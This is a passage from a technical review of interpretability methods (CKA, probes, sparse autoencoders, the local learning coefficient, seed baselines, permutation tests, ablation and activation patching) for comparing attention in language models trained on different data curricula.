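A few unusual inputs can determine the CKA score. Suppose a representation has one feature, which is −1 for half of 10,000 inputs and 1 for the rest. Comparing it with an identical copy gives a CKA of 1. If the feature's value for a single input in the copy moves further and further from the others, CKA falls towards 1/9,999, even though the other values haven't changed.

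Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived a general formula for this effect. If a share ρ of the inputs stays in place (at most half of them) and the rest move together in one direction, CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √D

as the distance grows. Here m is the average vector of the inputs that stay, s is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions. Such a shift has no effect on the network's output if the next layer doesn't read from the direction in which the inputs move.

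In one experiment, Davari and colleagues moved a whole class of images away from the others in a network's last hidden layer. CKA fell almost to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the changed representations with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also retrained a network to keep its outputs while producing the CKA values they chose. Its accuracy fell from 85.9 to 85.5 per cent when they raised the similarity between all its layers. They also made the table of CKA values between its layers look like a Christmas tree, with similar accuracy.

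High scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, even though their filters looked very different and probes showed that the layers weren't equally useful.

Most of these changes were deliberate, so they don't show how often ordinary training has the same effect. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with CKA when the training procedure is unknown or inconsistent, though they don't reject it. A controlled comparison of curricula avoids most of that problem. But if one curriculum leaves program code until the end, the vectors for code could shift as a group and lower the CKA score without changing what the model can do. Calculating CKA separately for each type of text would help detect this.

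*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can make their CKA very low.

Using few inputs has the opposite effect and raises the score. For two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with n inputs and p features, ordinary linear CKA is about p/(n + p). With 768 features, that is 0.88 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a correction for this bias, which comes partly from counting each input's similarity to itself. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used a corrected estimator on 25,000 inputs and checked it by shuffling one table's rows so that they no longer matched the other's. The score was at most 0.00054, so almost no upward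 bias remained. However, *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance, corrected or not, can be completely free of bias, and it proposes a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator.

If a study uses only a sample of the features, even corrected CKA can be too low, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). This mainly affects brain recordings, since researchers can read every feature of a transformer. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA needed about 10,000 images to become stable. A language study may need more than 10,000 tokens, because tokens from the same text aren't independent.

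*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) claims in its full title that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. For a language model, a row can represent one token, the last token of a text or an average over the whole text. Two models might arrange whole texts similarly but individual tokens differently, so studies should state what each row represents.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance all measure how similar two models are in the information that a linear function can read out. Researchers did not design these measures to show that two models have the same circuits, so even a reliable score is limited evidence that they do.

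### Probes

Researchers train a probe to predict a known label, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a model's hidden vectors, then test it on new vectors. Each model needs its own probe because the coordinates of hidden vectors differ between models, but researchers can compare the probes' accuracies directly.

A probe can succeed by memorising words instead of reading grammatical information. To control for this, researchers can shuffle the labels between words, so that every noun gets a random label but keeps it throughout the data. A probe that does well on these labels must have memorised them. The following figures are invented:

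| | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Model B | 92% | 60% | 32 points |

Model A's probe is more accurate, but model B provides better evidence of grammatical information. Shuffling the labels separately for every occurrence checks instead for errors such as overlap between the training and test data, because accuracy on new data should then be no better than guessing.

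The result also depends on the type of probe. In the earlier four-input example, suppose that inputs 1 and 3 are singular and inputs 2 and 4 are plural. A linear probe can classify all four inputs correctly from model A's small feature but at most three from model B, even though the models have a CKA of 0.99. A more complex probe could classify all four correctly from model B by checking whether its two features have the same sign.

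A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. If no later weights read from model A's small feature, the feature can't affect the output, but a probe on that layer would still be perfectly accurate. As with attention heads, showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention. Ding and colleagues add that a small set of probes may miss other differences between two representations.

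### Feature dictionaries

Probes can only find information that researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels. An autoencoder turns a hidden vector h into a much longer list of activations z and then reconstructs the vector:

z = σ(W₁h), ĥ = W₂z

The function σ sets most activations to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features small. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form a dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

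Two models' hidden vectors use different coordinates, so neither the vectors nor the feature directions in the models' dictionaries can be meaningfully compared directly. Researchers can instead check which features are active on the same tokens. They can also train a crosscoder, which learns one shared set of feature activations for both models and a separate set of directions for each. If a feature's direction vector is large in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature may be specific to the first model.

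The dictionary itself depends on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They matched the features one-to-one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the input weights and the output weights. Only 42 per cent of the roughly 33,000 features were shared. For a larger dictionary, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

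Many features found with only one seed had a clear interpretation. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders that used a penalty to limit the number of active features were more consistent across seeds than those with a fixed limit.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found features to be more reproducible. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature reappeared with another seed about 75 per cent of the time on average. This figure may be higher because they used a different model, a smaller dictionary (16,384 features) and a matching rule based only on the output weights. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features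 damaged the reconstruction and next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same part of the vector space in each dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide up the same information in different ways.

In a study of curricula, a feature missing from one model's dictionary isn't good evidence that the curriculum removed it, because two dictionaries trained on the same model may disagree just as much. Researchers should train several dictionaries per model and rely mainly on the features that recur across them.

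### The refined local learning coefficient

The refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely a component's weights need to be set. A head has a low coefficient if many changes to its weights leave the loss almost the same, and a high one if most changes raise the loss.

Let V(t) be the volume of the region around the current weights in which the loss changes by less than t. The coefficient is

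λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

as t approaches zero. Take a head with two weights, a and b, both currently zero. If changing them raises the loss by a² + b², the region is a circle with an area of πt. Halving t halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss rises by a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √t. Halving t divides the area by √2, so λ = 0.5. The second head is simpler because one of its weights doesn't matter.

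The coefficient is called "refined" because researchers can vary the weights of one head while keeping the rest of the model fixed, and can calculate the loss on any data they choose. Real heads have too many weights to measure the volume directly, so researchers usually take small, random steps around the trained weights and estimate λ from the average rise in loss.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked the refined local learning coefficient of every head in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged by type, and a clustering algorithm that used only the curves recovered the types. Induction heads had low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences had high ones.

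Two induction heads ended with nearly the same coefficient on the full training data but different coefficients on program code. Wang and colleagues predicted that the head with the higher coefficient on code had partly specialised in it. They then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions worsened most. As expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters when that head was disabled.

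Researchers could use this ability to separate heads by type of data to compare curricula. If one curriculum puts code at the end, they could measure whether its heads depend more on code than the corresponding heads in a model trained on data in random order. Wang and colleagues did not vary the order of the data, however. Their theory also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They can't guarantee the exact values of their estimates, but they expect the ranking of heads to be correct. A small difference between two models would therefore be weak evidence.

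### Which measure suits which question?

| Question | Suitable measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Do two models arrange the same inputs similarly? | Corrected linear CKA and Procrustes distance | Use many inputs and check for outliers |
| Can a linear function predict one model's vectors from the other's? | Linear regression in both directions | Test it on new inputs |
| Is a particular piece of information easy to read? | A probe | Compare with shuffled labels |
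| Does one model have features that the other lacks? | A crosscoder, or several dictionaries per model | Repeat with different seeds |
| When do heads take on different roles, and for which data? | The refined local learning coefficient | Trust the ranking more than the values |
| Does the model use a difference to make its predictions? | An intervention such as ablation or activation patching | Measure the effect on the output |

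Procrustes distance is better than CKA for grouping runs by similarity because it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two runs is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. With CKA, two runs can both appear close to a third and still be farther apart than that sum.

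## How much do attention patterns vary with the random seed alone?

Models that differ only in their random seed can have quite different attention patterns, especially in the middle layers. The seed baseline is the typical size of this difference. Suppose the total variation distance between a curriculum model and a random-order model is 0.30. This is a large effect if two random-order models are usually 0.10 apart, but no effect if they are usually 0.30 apart.

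### Retraining the same models

Bali and colleagues trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations, for a total of 1,210 runs. Twenty-four of these were all the combinations of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, feed-forward blocks or none, and two optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into training steps). They trained each of the 24 configurations 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with each optimiser. They trained each of those 5 times on 9 billion tokens.

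For each configuration, they chose one run as the anchor and compared its heads with those of every other run, using 100 short prompts. The stability of an anchor head h is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) Σₙ maxₖ s(h, k)

where N is the number of runs, n stands for each of the other runs, and k for the heads in the same layer of run n. The similarity s(h, k) is the cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns, averaged over the prompts. If a head's best matches in three other runs have similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, its stability is 0.80.

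In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward blocks, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was 40 to 80 per cent of the way through. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, most still matched best with a head in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers often matched best with one in a neighbouring layer.

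The drop in similarity with longer prompts can't come from a change of subject, because the shorter prompts were the beginnings of the longer ones. A baseline for variation between seeds, if measured on short prompts, would be too low for comparing curricula on long texts.

The choice of optimiser mattered too. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues replaced Adam, a common optimiser, with AdamW, a version whose weight decay keeps the parameters smaller. Stability rose clearly in all the models without feed-forward blocks and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them, but only slightly in the 2- and 4-layer models with them. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, hardly changed. So two training methods with nearly the same loss can differ in how consistently they produce the same heads. For GPT-2 small, the learning rate was also twice as high with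 AdamW (0.0001 instead of 0.00005), so weight decay may not be the only cause. The smaller models provide better evidence because they had the same learning rate with both optimisers.

The residual stream appeared more stable across seeds than the heads, which would help explain how runs with different heads can make similar predictions. But the stability scores for the two are not directly comparable. Bali and colleagues measured heads by the cosine similarity of their best matches and the residual stream by CKA, which can be high when only the largest features agree. To show how much more stable the stream is, they would have needed to apply the same measure to it and to the heads' outputs.

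The stability score has other limits:

- Every comparison involves the anchor, so an unusual anchor would lower all of them. With 50 runs, comparing every run with every other would give 1,225 pairs instead of 49.
- Because anchor heads can share a partner, stability depends on how similar the heads in a layer are to each other. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, almost any of them is a good match, even if none has a consistent role. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours more than heads in the middle layers did, so this may account for some of the dip.

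A curriculum study therefore has to measure its own baseline rather than use 0.70. It has to do so with the same model size, texts, distance and head-matching method that it uses to compare the curricula.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine new seeds to each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this makes 50 runs, each with 154 checkpoints over about 300 billion tokens. Researchers can use them to measure a seed baseline without training any models themselves.

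Final accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers often differed. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training. If each question has four options and the models choose each one equally often, two models agree by chance on 25 per cent of the questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 63 per cent (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75).

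Agreement was higher earlier in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were giving the same wrong answers by default. Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement between next-token predictions also peaked early, when the models mostly reproduced overall word frequencies. The seed baseline therefore depends on the stage of training, so a study should measure it at the same checkpoints as the difference between curricula.

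*PolyPythias* doesn't measure attention, but Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. These heads emerged at around step 1,000 in every run. The strongest head's average weight on the previous token followed almost the same curve in different seeds, with an average correlation of 0.99. The strongest head's position in the network varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, for instance, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott did not test whether the heads served the same function in the models' predictions.

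Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their training loss had sudden spikes, and their accuracy ended more than two standard deviations from the average. Kishino and colleagues found that these two runs' predictions also differed much more from those of the other seeds, and left both runs out when calculating the typical divergence between seeds.

A random sample of five of these ten runs would include at least one of the outliers 78 per cent of the time. In a curriculum study, an outlier in the random-order group would raise the seed baseline and could hide a real effect. Researchers should therefore set a rule for excluding runs in advance, base it on the loss rather than the attention patterns, and report the results with and without the excluded runs. If spikes occur mainly under one curriculum, they may be an effect of that curriculum, and excluding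 those runs would remove that effect from the results.

### Starting values and data order

In *PolyPythias*, the main seeds control the starting values and the data order. They also change the contents of the training sequences, because the software shuffles the documents before joining them into fixed-length sequences.

A model's starting values and the random order of its training data each affect what it writes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of several language models had written a text. The classifiers could tell models apart when only the starting values differed or only the data order differed, and they were most accurate when both did.

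In some studies, changing the seed changes less than intended. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, the seed changed the starting values but was never passed to the code that shuffled the data, so all three runs in each group had the same batches in the same order. The paper therefore treats its standard deviations as a lower bound on the full variation between seeds. Such a baseline would be too low for comparing curricula, which necessarily have different data orders.

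According to EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* model card, the Pythia models with 160 million parameters include three runs that vary only the data order and three that vary only the starting values. Researchers could compare the attention distances within each set to see which matters more, although three runs per set give only a rough estimate.

### A permutation test

To test for an effect of the curriculum, a researcher can compare distances between curricula with distances within each curriculum. Let R be the random-order runs and C the curriculum runs, matched on loss within the chosen tolerance. The test statistic is

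T = D(R, C) − ½ [D(R, R) + D(C, C)]

where D(R, C) is the mean distance over all pairs with one run from each group, and D(R, R) and D(C, C) are the mean distances between different runs in the same group. The distance between two runs is an average over matched heads and over texts. Here is an invented example with three runs per group:

| | R2 | R3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
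| R2 | | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| R3 | | | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| C1 | | | | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| C2 | | | | | 0.21 |

The mean distance is 0.30 between the groups and 0.21 within each group, so T = 0.09. On average, models from different curricula are about 43 per cent further apart than models that differ only in their seed.

If the curriculum has no effect, the labels R and C are arbitrary, and any other division of the six runs into two groups of three is as likely to give a high T as the real one. A permutation test calculates T for every division. Exchanging R3 and C3, for example, gives T = −0.007. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, with T at least as high as the observed value.

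There are 20 ways to choose which three runs get the label R, but swapping the two labels throughout doesn't change T, so only 10 divisions are distinct. In the example, the groups are very clearly separated. The real division has the highest T, and the other nine values are below 0.01. The p-value is still 1/10, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible with three runs in each group, so the test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

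| Runs per group | Distinct divisions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 6,435 | 0.0002 |

With one run per group, no test is possible because there is no distance within a group to compare with. Four runs per group are enough only if the real division gives the highest T, while five leave some room for noise.

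If curriculum runs take a lot of compute, it can help to use fewer of them than random-order runs. With unequal groups, swapping all the labels changes the group sizes, so every division of the runs counts separately. Three curriculum runs and ten random-order runs give 286 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/286, or about 0.0035.

*Reviews* (2021), a paper on distances between brain networks, describes a permutation test that uses only the mean distance between groups. When the groups are the same size, this test gives the same p-value as T. The sum of all the distances doesn't depend on the labels, so a higher mean between groups always goes with a lower mean within them. But T also shows how far the difference between curricula exceeds the seed baseline.

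A low p-value shows that the two sets of runs differ, but not how. A curriculum that makes training less predictable may spread its runs more widely around the same average pattern, which can also raise T. Researchers should therefore report D(R, R) and D(C, C) separately. A high p-value doesn't show that two curricula produce the same attention patterns, just as a non-significant difference in loss doesn't show that two losses match.

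### Heads and prompts are not extra runs

All the heads in a model develop in the same training run. If the seed makes attention more focused than usual, many of them will share the effect, and measuring more heads won't remove it. Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts gives 14,400 attention patterns, but with a single run per curriculum, all the patterns for each curriculum come from one seed. At least one published comparison of curricula still treats heads as separate samples.

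Suppose that a researcher averages some property of attention, such as entropy, over h heads in each of n runs. The standard error of the group average is

√[σ²ᵣ/n + σ²ₕ/(nh)]

where σᵣ is the standard deviation between runs and σₕ the standard deviation between heads within a run. If σᵣ = 0.05 and σₕ = 0.20, three runs with 144 heads each give a standard error of 0.030. Treating the 432 heads as independent would give 0.010, a third of the correct value. Ten times as many heads per model would reduce the correct value only to 0.029, but ten times as many runs would reduce it to 0.010.

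A permutation test over prompts could show that two particular models attend differently, but models that differ only in their seed often do too. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) describe a similar limitation in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, where they compared image classifiers by randomly exchanging two models' predictions on individual test images. They point out that this tests whether one trained model is better than another, not whether one design is better, because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

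The distances between runs aren't independent either. Five runs per group give 45 distances, but each run contributes to nine of them, so an ordinary t-test on the distances would overstate the evidence. The permutation test avoids this by moving whole runs between groups, along with all their distances.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, follows the same principle. It averages scores across checkpoints within each seed before comparing conditions, and it notes that its 200 evaluation questions don't count as 200 training seeds. A curriculum study can likewise average over heads, prompts and checkpoints to get one number for each run or pair of runs.

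### Pairs with the same starting values

Researchers can reduce the noise by training one random-order model and one curriculum model from each set of starting values. The following invented figures show the average attention entropy, in nats, for six such pairs:

| Starting values | Random order | Curriculum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 2.38 | −0.07 |
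| 3 | 2.30 | 2.26 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.55 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 2.21 | 2.17 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 2.38 | 2.30 | −0.08 |

Entropy in the random-order runs ranges from 2.10 to 2.62, so an unpaired comparison would probably miss an average difference of 0.06. But the curriculum model has the lower entropy in every pair. If the curriculum had no effect, the labels in each pair would be interchangeable, so each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Only two of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs (all negative and all positive) give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

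The test has to swap labels only within pairs, not among all twelve runs, because runs with the same starting values may resemble each other. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also notes that equal means aren't enough for the sign test to be valid. Either the two results in each pair must be interchangeable, or the differences must be independent and symmetrically distributed around zero.

For distances between attention patterns, the labels can again be swapped within each pair, and T is calculated for every combination of swaps. D(R, C) should leave out the distance between the two members of a pair. They are always in different groups, so this distance can't affect the p-value, but their shared starting values may make it unusually small, which would make T too low.

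Pairing the runs limits how low the p-value can go, because it leaves fewer possible arrangements. As *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) explains, five pairs have only 32 combinations of signs, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.0625, even if all the differences point the same way. The same ten runs could reach 0.008 without pairing. A paired design therefore needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05, and it is most useful when starting values cause much of the variation.

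Two models trained with the same seed number can still differ in their starting weights or data order. In an early version of *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026), models with 10 and 32 heads each used a single random number generator, first to set their starting weights and then to order their data. The two designs used different amounts of random numbers for the weights, so their data orders differed despite the shared seed. In a curriculum study, the starting weights could differ instead if the software orders the data first. Using separate generators for the weights and the data order prevents this, and the two models' weights should be exactly equal at step 0.

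### Random-order and reversed-order controls

Each random-order run should have its own shuffle. If they all share one, D(R, R) doesn't include variation from data order, and T may be high only because the curriculum uses a different order.

Curriculum runs can have a similar problem. If a study sorts all its texts by word frequency, every curriculum run trains on the same sequence. These runs may resemble each other just because they share an order, and T could be positive for any fixed order, even a random one. One solution is to divide the sorted texts into stages and reshuffle the texts within each stage for every run. If the order has to be fixed, the study can train additional groups of runs, where all runs in a group share one random order, and check whether the curriculum differs from ordinary random order more than these groups do.

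A reversed-order control helps to separate the effect of a curriculum's direction from the effects of its other properties. Sorting texts by difficulty also groups similar texts together, whichever end comes first. If the attention patterns from both sorted orders differ from those from random order but not from each other, the grouping is a more likely explanation than starting with easy texts. If they also differ from each other, the direction matters, but the cause could be the last texts rather than the first. The runs with little or no learning-rate decay in the loss-matching protocol can help to check this.

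Reversing a curriculum that changes the task mixture can also change the mixture on which training ends. Bruijns and colleagues' curriculum moved from 90:10 to 50:50, so its exact reverse would end at 90:10. A better counterpart would start at 10:90 and also end at 50:50, so that the curricula differ only in which task dominates at the beginning.

All of these groups still represent a single choice of model size, learning rate and other settings. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) warns that varying only the seed covers a small and biased part of the models that a given design can produce. For example, Adam and AdamW differ in how consistent they make heads, and the same curriculum effect would be easier to detect with the more consistent optimiser. Repeating the comparison with a second optimiser or learning rate would show whether the effect depends on that choice.

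### Testing many heads

Researchers may also want to know which heads differ between curricula. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5 per cent level would produce about seven false positives on average if the curriculum had no effect.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. For 144 tests, it ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies the method separately to seven families of 10 to 150 related tests each.

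With few runs, Holm's method can make it impossible to find a significant difference. Its first threshold for 144 heads is about 0.00035, but comparing five runs with five others can't give a p-value below 0.008. Meeting the first threshold takes at least eight runs per group. Testing the 12 layers instead of the individual heads raises it to 0.0042, which six runs per group can meet.

Another method calculates T for every head in each division of the runs and records only the highest value. A head's corrected p-value is the share of divisions in which this highest value is at least as large as the head's own T in the real division. With five runs per group, the corrected p-value can still be as low as 0.008, no matter how many heads the model has. Dividing each head's T by its standard deviation across the divisions keeps the noisiest heads from dominating the highest values.

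Tests of individual heads also require a consistent way to identify a head across runs. One option is to train a separate reference model that belongs to neither group and match each run's heads one-to-one to the reference model's heads, without using the curriculum labels. If a head has no good counterpart in some runs, it is more reliable to test the whole layer or a measure of a known function, such as the highest induction score in the model.

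## How can one test whether an attention difference matters?

A difference in attention affects a model's behaviour only if changing the attention would change the model's output. To test this, researchers alter one part of a trained model's computation while it processes a text, without changing its weights, and measure how its predictions change. These interventions range from removing a whole layer's attention to changing a single entry in an attention pattern.

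### Ablation

Mean ablation removes everything that a component passes on about a particular text. Bruijns and colleagues apply it to a whole attention block, which contains all the heads in a layer:

1. Run the model on the evaluation texts and average the block's output, separately for each position.
2. Run the model again with these averages in place of the block's real output.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two runs.

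Earlier layers work as before. Later layers keep their normal weights but receive a changed input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer using the mean because zero has no special meaning inside a network. For example, if one entry of a block's output always lies between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a zero there.

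Removing a block's output removes both the attention patterns and the information that the heads move, so it can't show which of them mattered. Two narrower interventions change only the attention weights. Uniform attention gives every visible token the same weight, so the head still averages the value vectors but no longer selects among them. The other intervention sets the weight on one token, c, to zero and rescales the rest of the row to sum to 1:

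new weight of token j = αⱼ / (1 − α_c)

The first section's example had a head that attended from "sat" to three tokens with the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The interventions change its output as follows (the mean in the last row is invented):

| Intervention | Weights on "the", "cat", "sat" | Head output at "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | (0.34, 0.76) |
| Uniform attention | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (0.67, 0.67) |
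| No attention to "cat" | 0.731, 0, 0.269 | (1.00, 0.27) |
| Mean ablation | Irrelevant | (0.50, 0.60) for every text |

If uniform attention lowers accuracy, the model probably depends on the head's selection of tokens. If removing the weight on "cat" lowers accuracy, the model probably depends on this head's attention to that token. A result where accuracy does not fall is less informative, because information about "cat" can also reach "sat" through other heads or through positions that copied it in an earlier layer. And if "cat" had nearly all the weight, rescaling the remaining weights would make the head pass on information from tokens that normally get almost no weight.

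### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from a run on a different input. Researchers choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and usually proceed in three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record its answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one internal value with the saved one.

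If the model now answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", the replaced value carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the choice of inputs determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would locate information about the language instead. For the two copying tasks, Bruijns and colleagues kept the final question and changed the answers in the preceding examples to follow the other task's rule.

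The recovery score is the share of the lost performance that a patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If accuracy is 98 per cent on clean inputs, 4 per cent on corrupted inputs and 51 per cent after patching, the recovery score is (51 − 4)/(98 − 4) = 47/94 = 0.5. The same average could come from partial recovery in every run or from full recovery in half of the runs and none in the others, so a study should report the score for each run. Two models can also have different scores for the same gain in accuracy. A gain of 10 percentage points is a recovery of 0.11 if corruption lowered accuracy from 98 to 4 per cent, but 0.20 if accuracy fell only to 48 per cent.

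Accuracy also misses changes that are too small to alter an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference (a logit is a token's raw score before the final softmax). Changes in probability depend heavily on the starting point, and the same 2-point rise in a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

The logit difference can be misleading when a patch damages the model. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 4 higher than the wrong one's in the clean run and 4 lower in the corrupted run. A patch that makes the two logits equal gives a difference of 0 and a recovery of (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5, even if the model can no longer produce either answer. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules, therefore also records whether the preferred answer changes. It counts a change only if the two answers together keep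 at least 30 per cent of the probability.

Patching can also go in the other direction, from a corrupted run into a clean one. The two directions answer different questions. Restoring a clean value tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the correct answer, while inserting a corrupted value tests whether the clean one is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B:

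| Patch | The answer needs both A and B | The answer needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | Breaks the answer | No effect |

A study that patched in only one direction could therefore mistake a difference in redundancy between models trained on two curricula for a difference in whether a component takes part in the task. Another limitation is that restoring a late component can also restore the work of earlier layers, because the component received input from all of them in the clean run.

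Researchers can isolate attention by patching queries, keys and values separately, as Bruijns and colleagues did. Replacing a layer's queries or keys changes only where its heads attend, while replacing its values changes only the information they move. Path patching, a more specific method, sends the replacement activation to a single later component. It can show, for example, whether a head affects the output directly or only through another head.

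### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution calculates how much each component adds to a token's logit, without changing the model. It relies on the residual stream being a sum of the components' outputs. If cᵢ is component i's output at the last position, its contribution is

(cᵢ/σ) · (γ ∘ u)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual stream's entries, γ contains the learned scales of the final normalisation step, u is the token's vector in the output matrix, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Bruijns and colleagues fix σ at its value in the original run, so the contributions add up to approximately the token's logit.

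| Component | Contribution to "Rome" | Contribution to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 3.5 |

In this invented example, head B adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit but doesn't help the model choose between the two cities. Head A accounts for the whole difference of 2.5.

A head's contribution doesn't measure how necessary the head is. A head that only affects where a later head attends may contribute almost nothing directly, even if the task is impossible without it. Previous-token heads do this in the circuit for repeated text. When Xu (2026, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*) disabled eight of them in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the model's accuracy in continuing repeated random tokens fell from 4.05 per cent to zero. A head with a large contribution may also be unnecessary if another component can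 take its place.

### The same intervention in two models

The simplest way to compare two curricula is to run the same intervention on every model and measure its effect within each. The models' internal representations don't need to be aligned, because no model receives another's internal values. Each model provides one number, such as the drop in accuracy after mean ablation of layer 2, and a permutation test can compare these numbers between the two curricula.

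Removing the same-numbered heads from two models is not necessarily the same test, because those heads can do different things in each model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model with six seeds on short stories, mixed with texts that mention a secret code word and later ask for it. In the run with seed 42, four heads in the first layer attended to the code word, and zeroing their outputs lowered accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent. In the run with seed 271, the four heads Xu identified were all in the last two layers. Zeroing the heads with those same numbers in the seed-42 model had almost no effect.

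The reverse comparison is less clear. Xu's table shows that disabling the seed-42 heads in the seed-271 model lowered accuracy from 53 to 25 per cent, about as much as disabling that model's own four heads. But a figure caption in the same paper reports no such effect from disabling other seeds' heads, and the table has no control in which other first-layer heads are disabled. Researchers should therefore choose the heads in each model by the same rule, such as a minimum induction score, or disable the same whole layer in each.

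The size of the intervention can also differ between models. Zeroing an attention weight of 0.40 changes a row more than zeroing one of 0.10, so the model that attends more to a token may show a larger effect only because zeroing removes more weight. Reporting the original weight next to the effect lets readers see this difference.

### Moving activations and attention patterns between models

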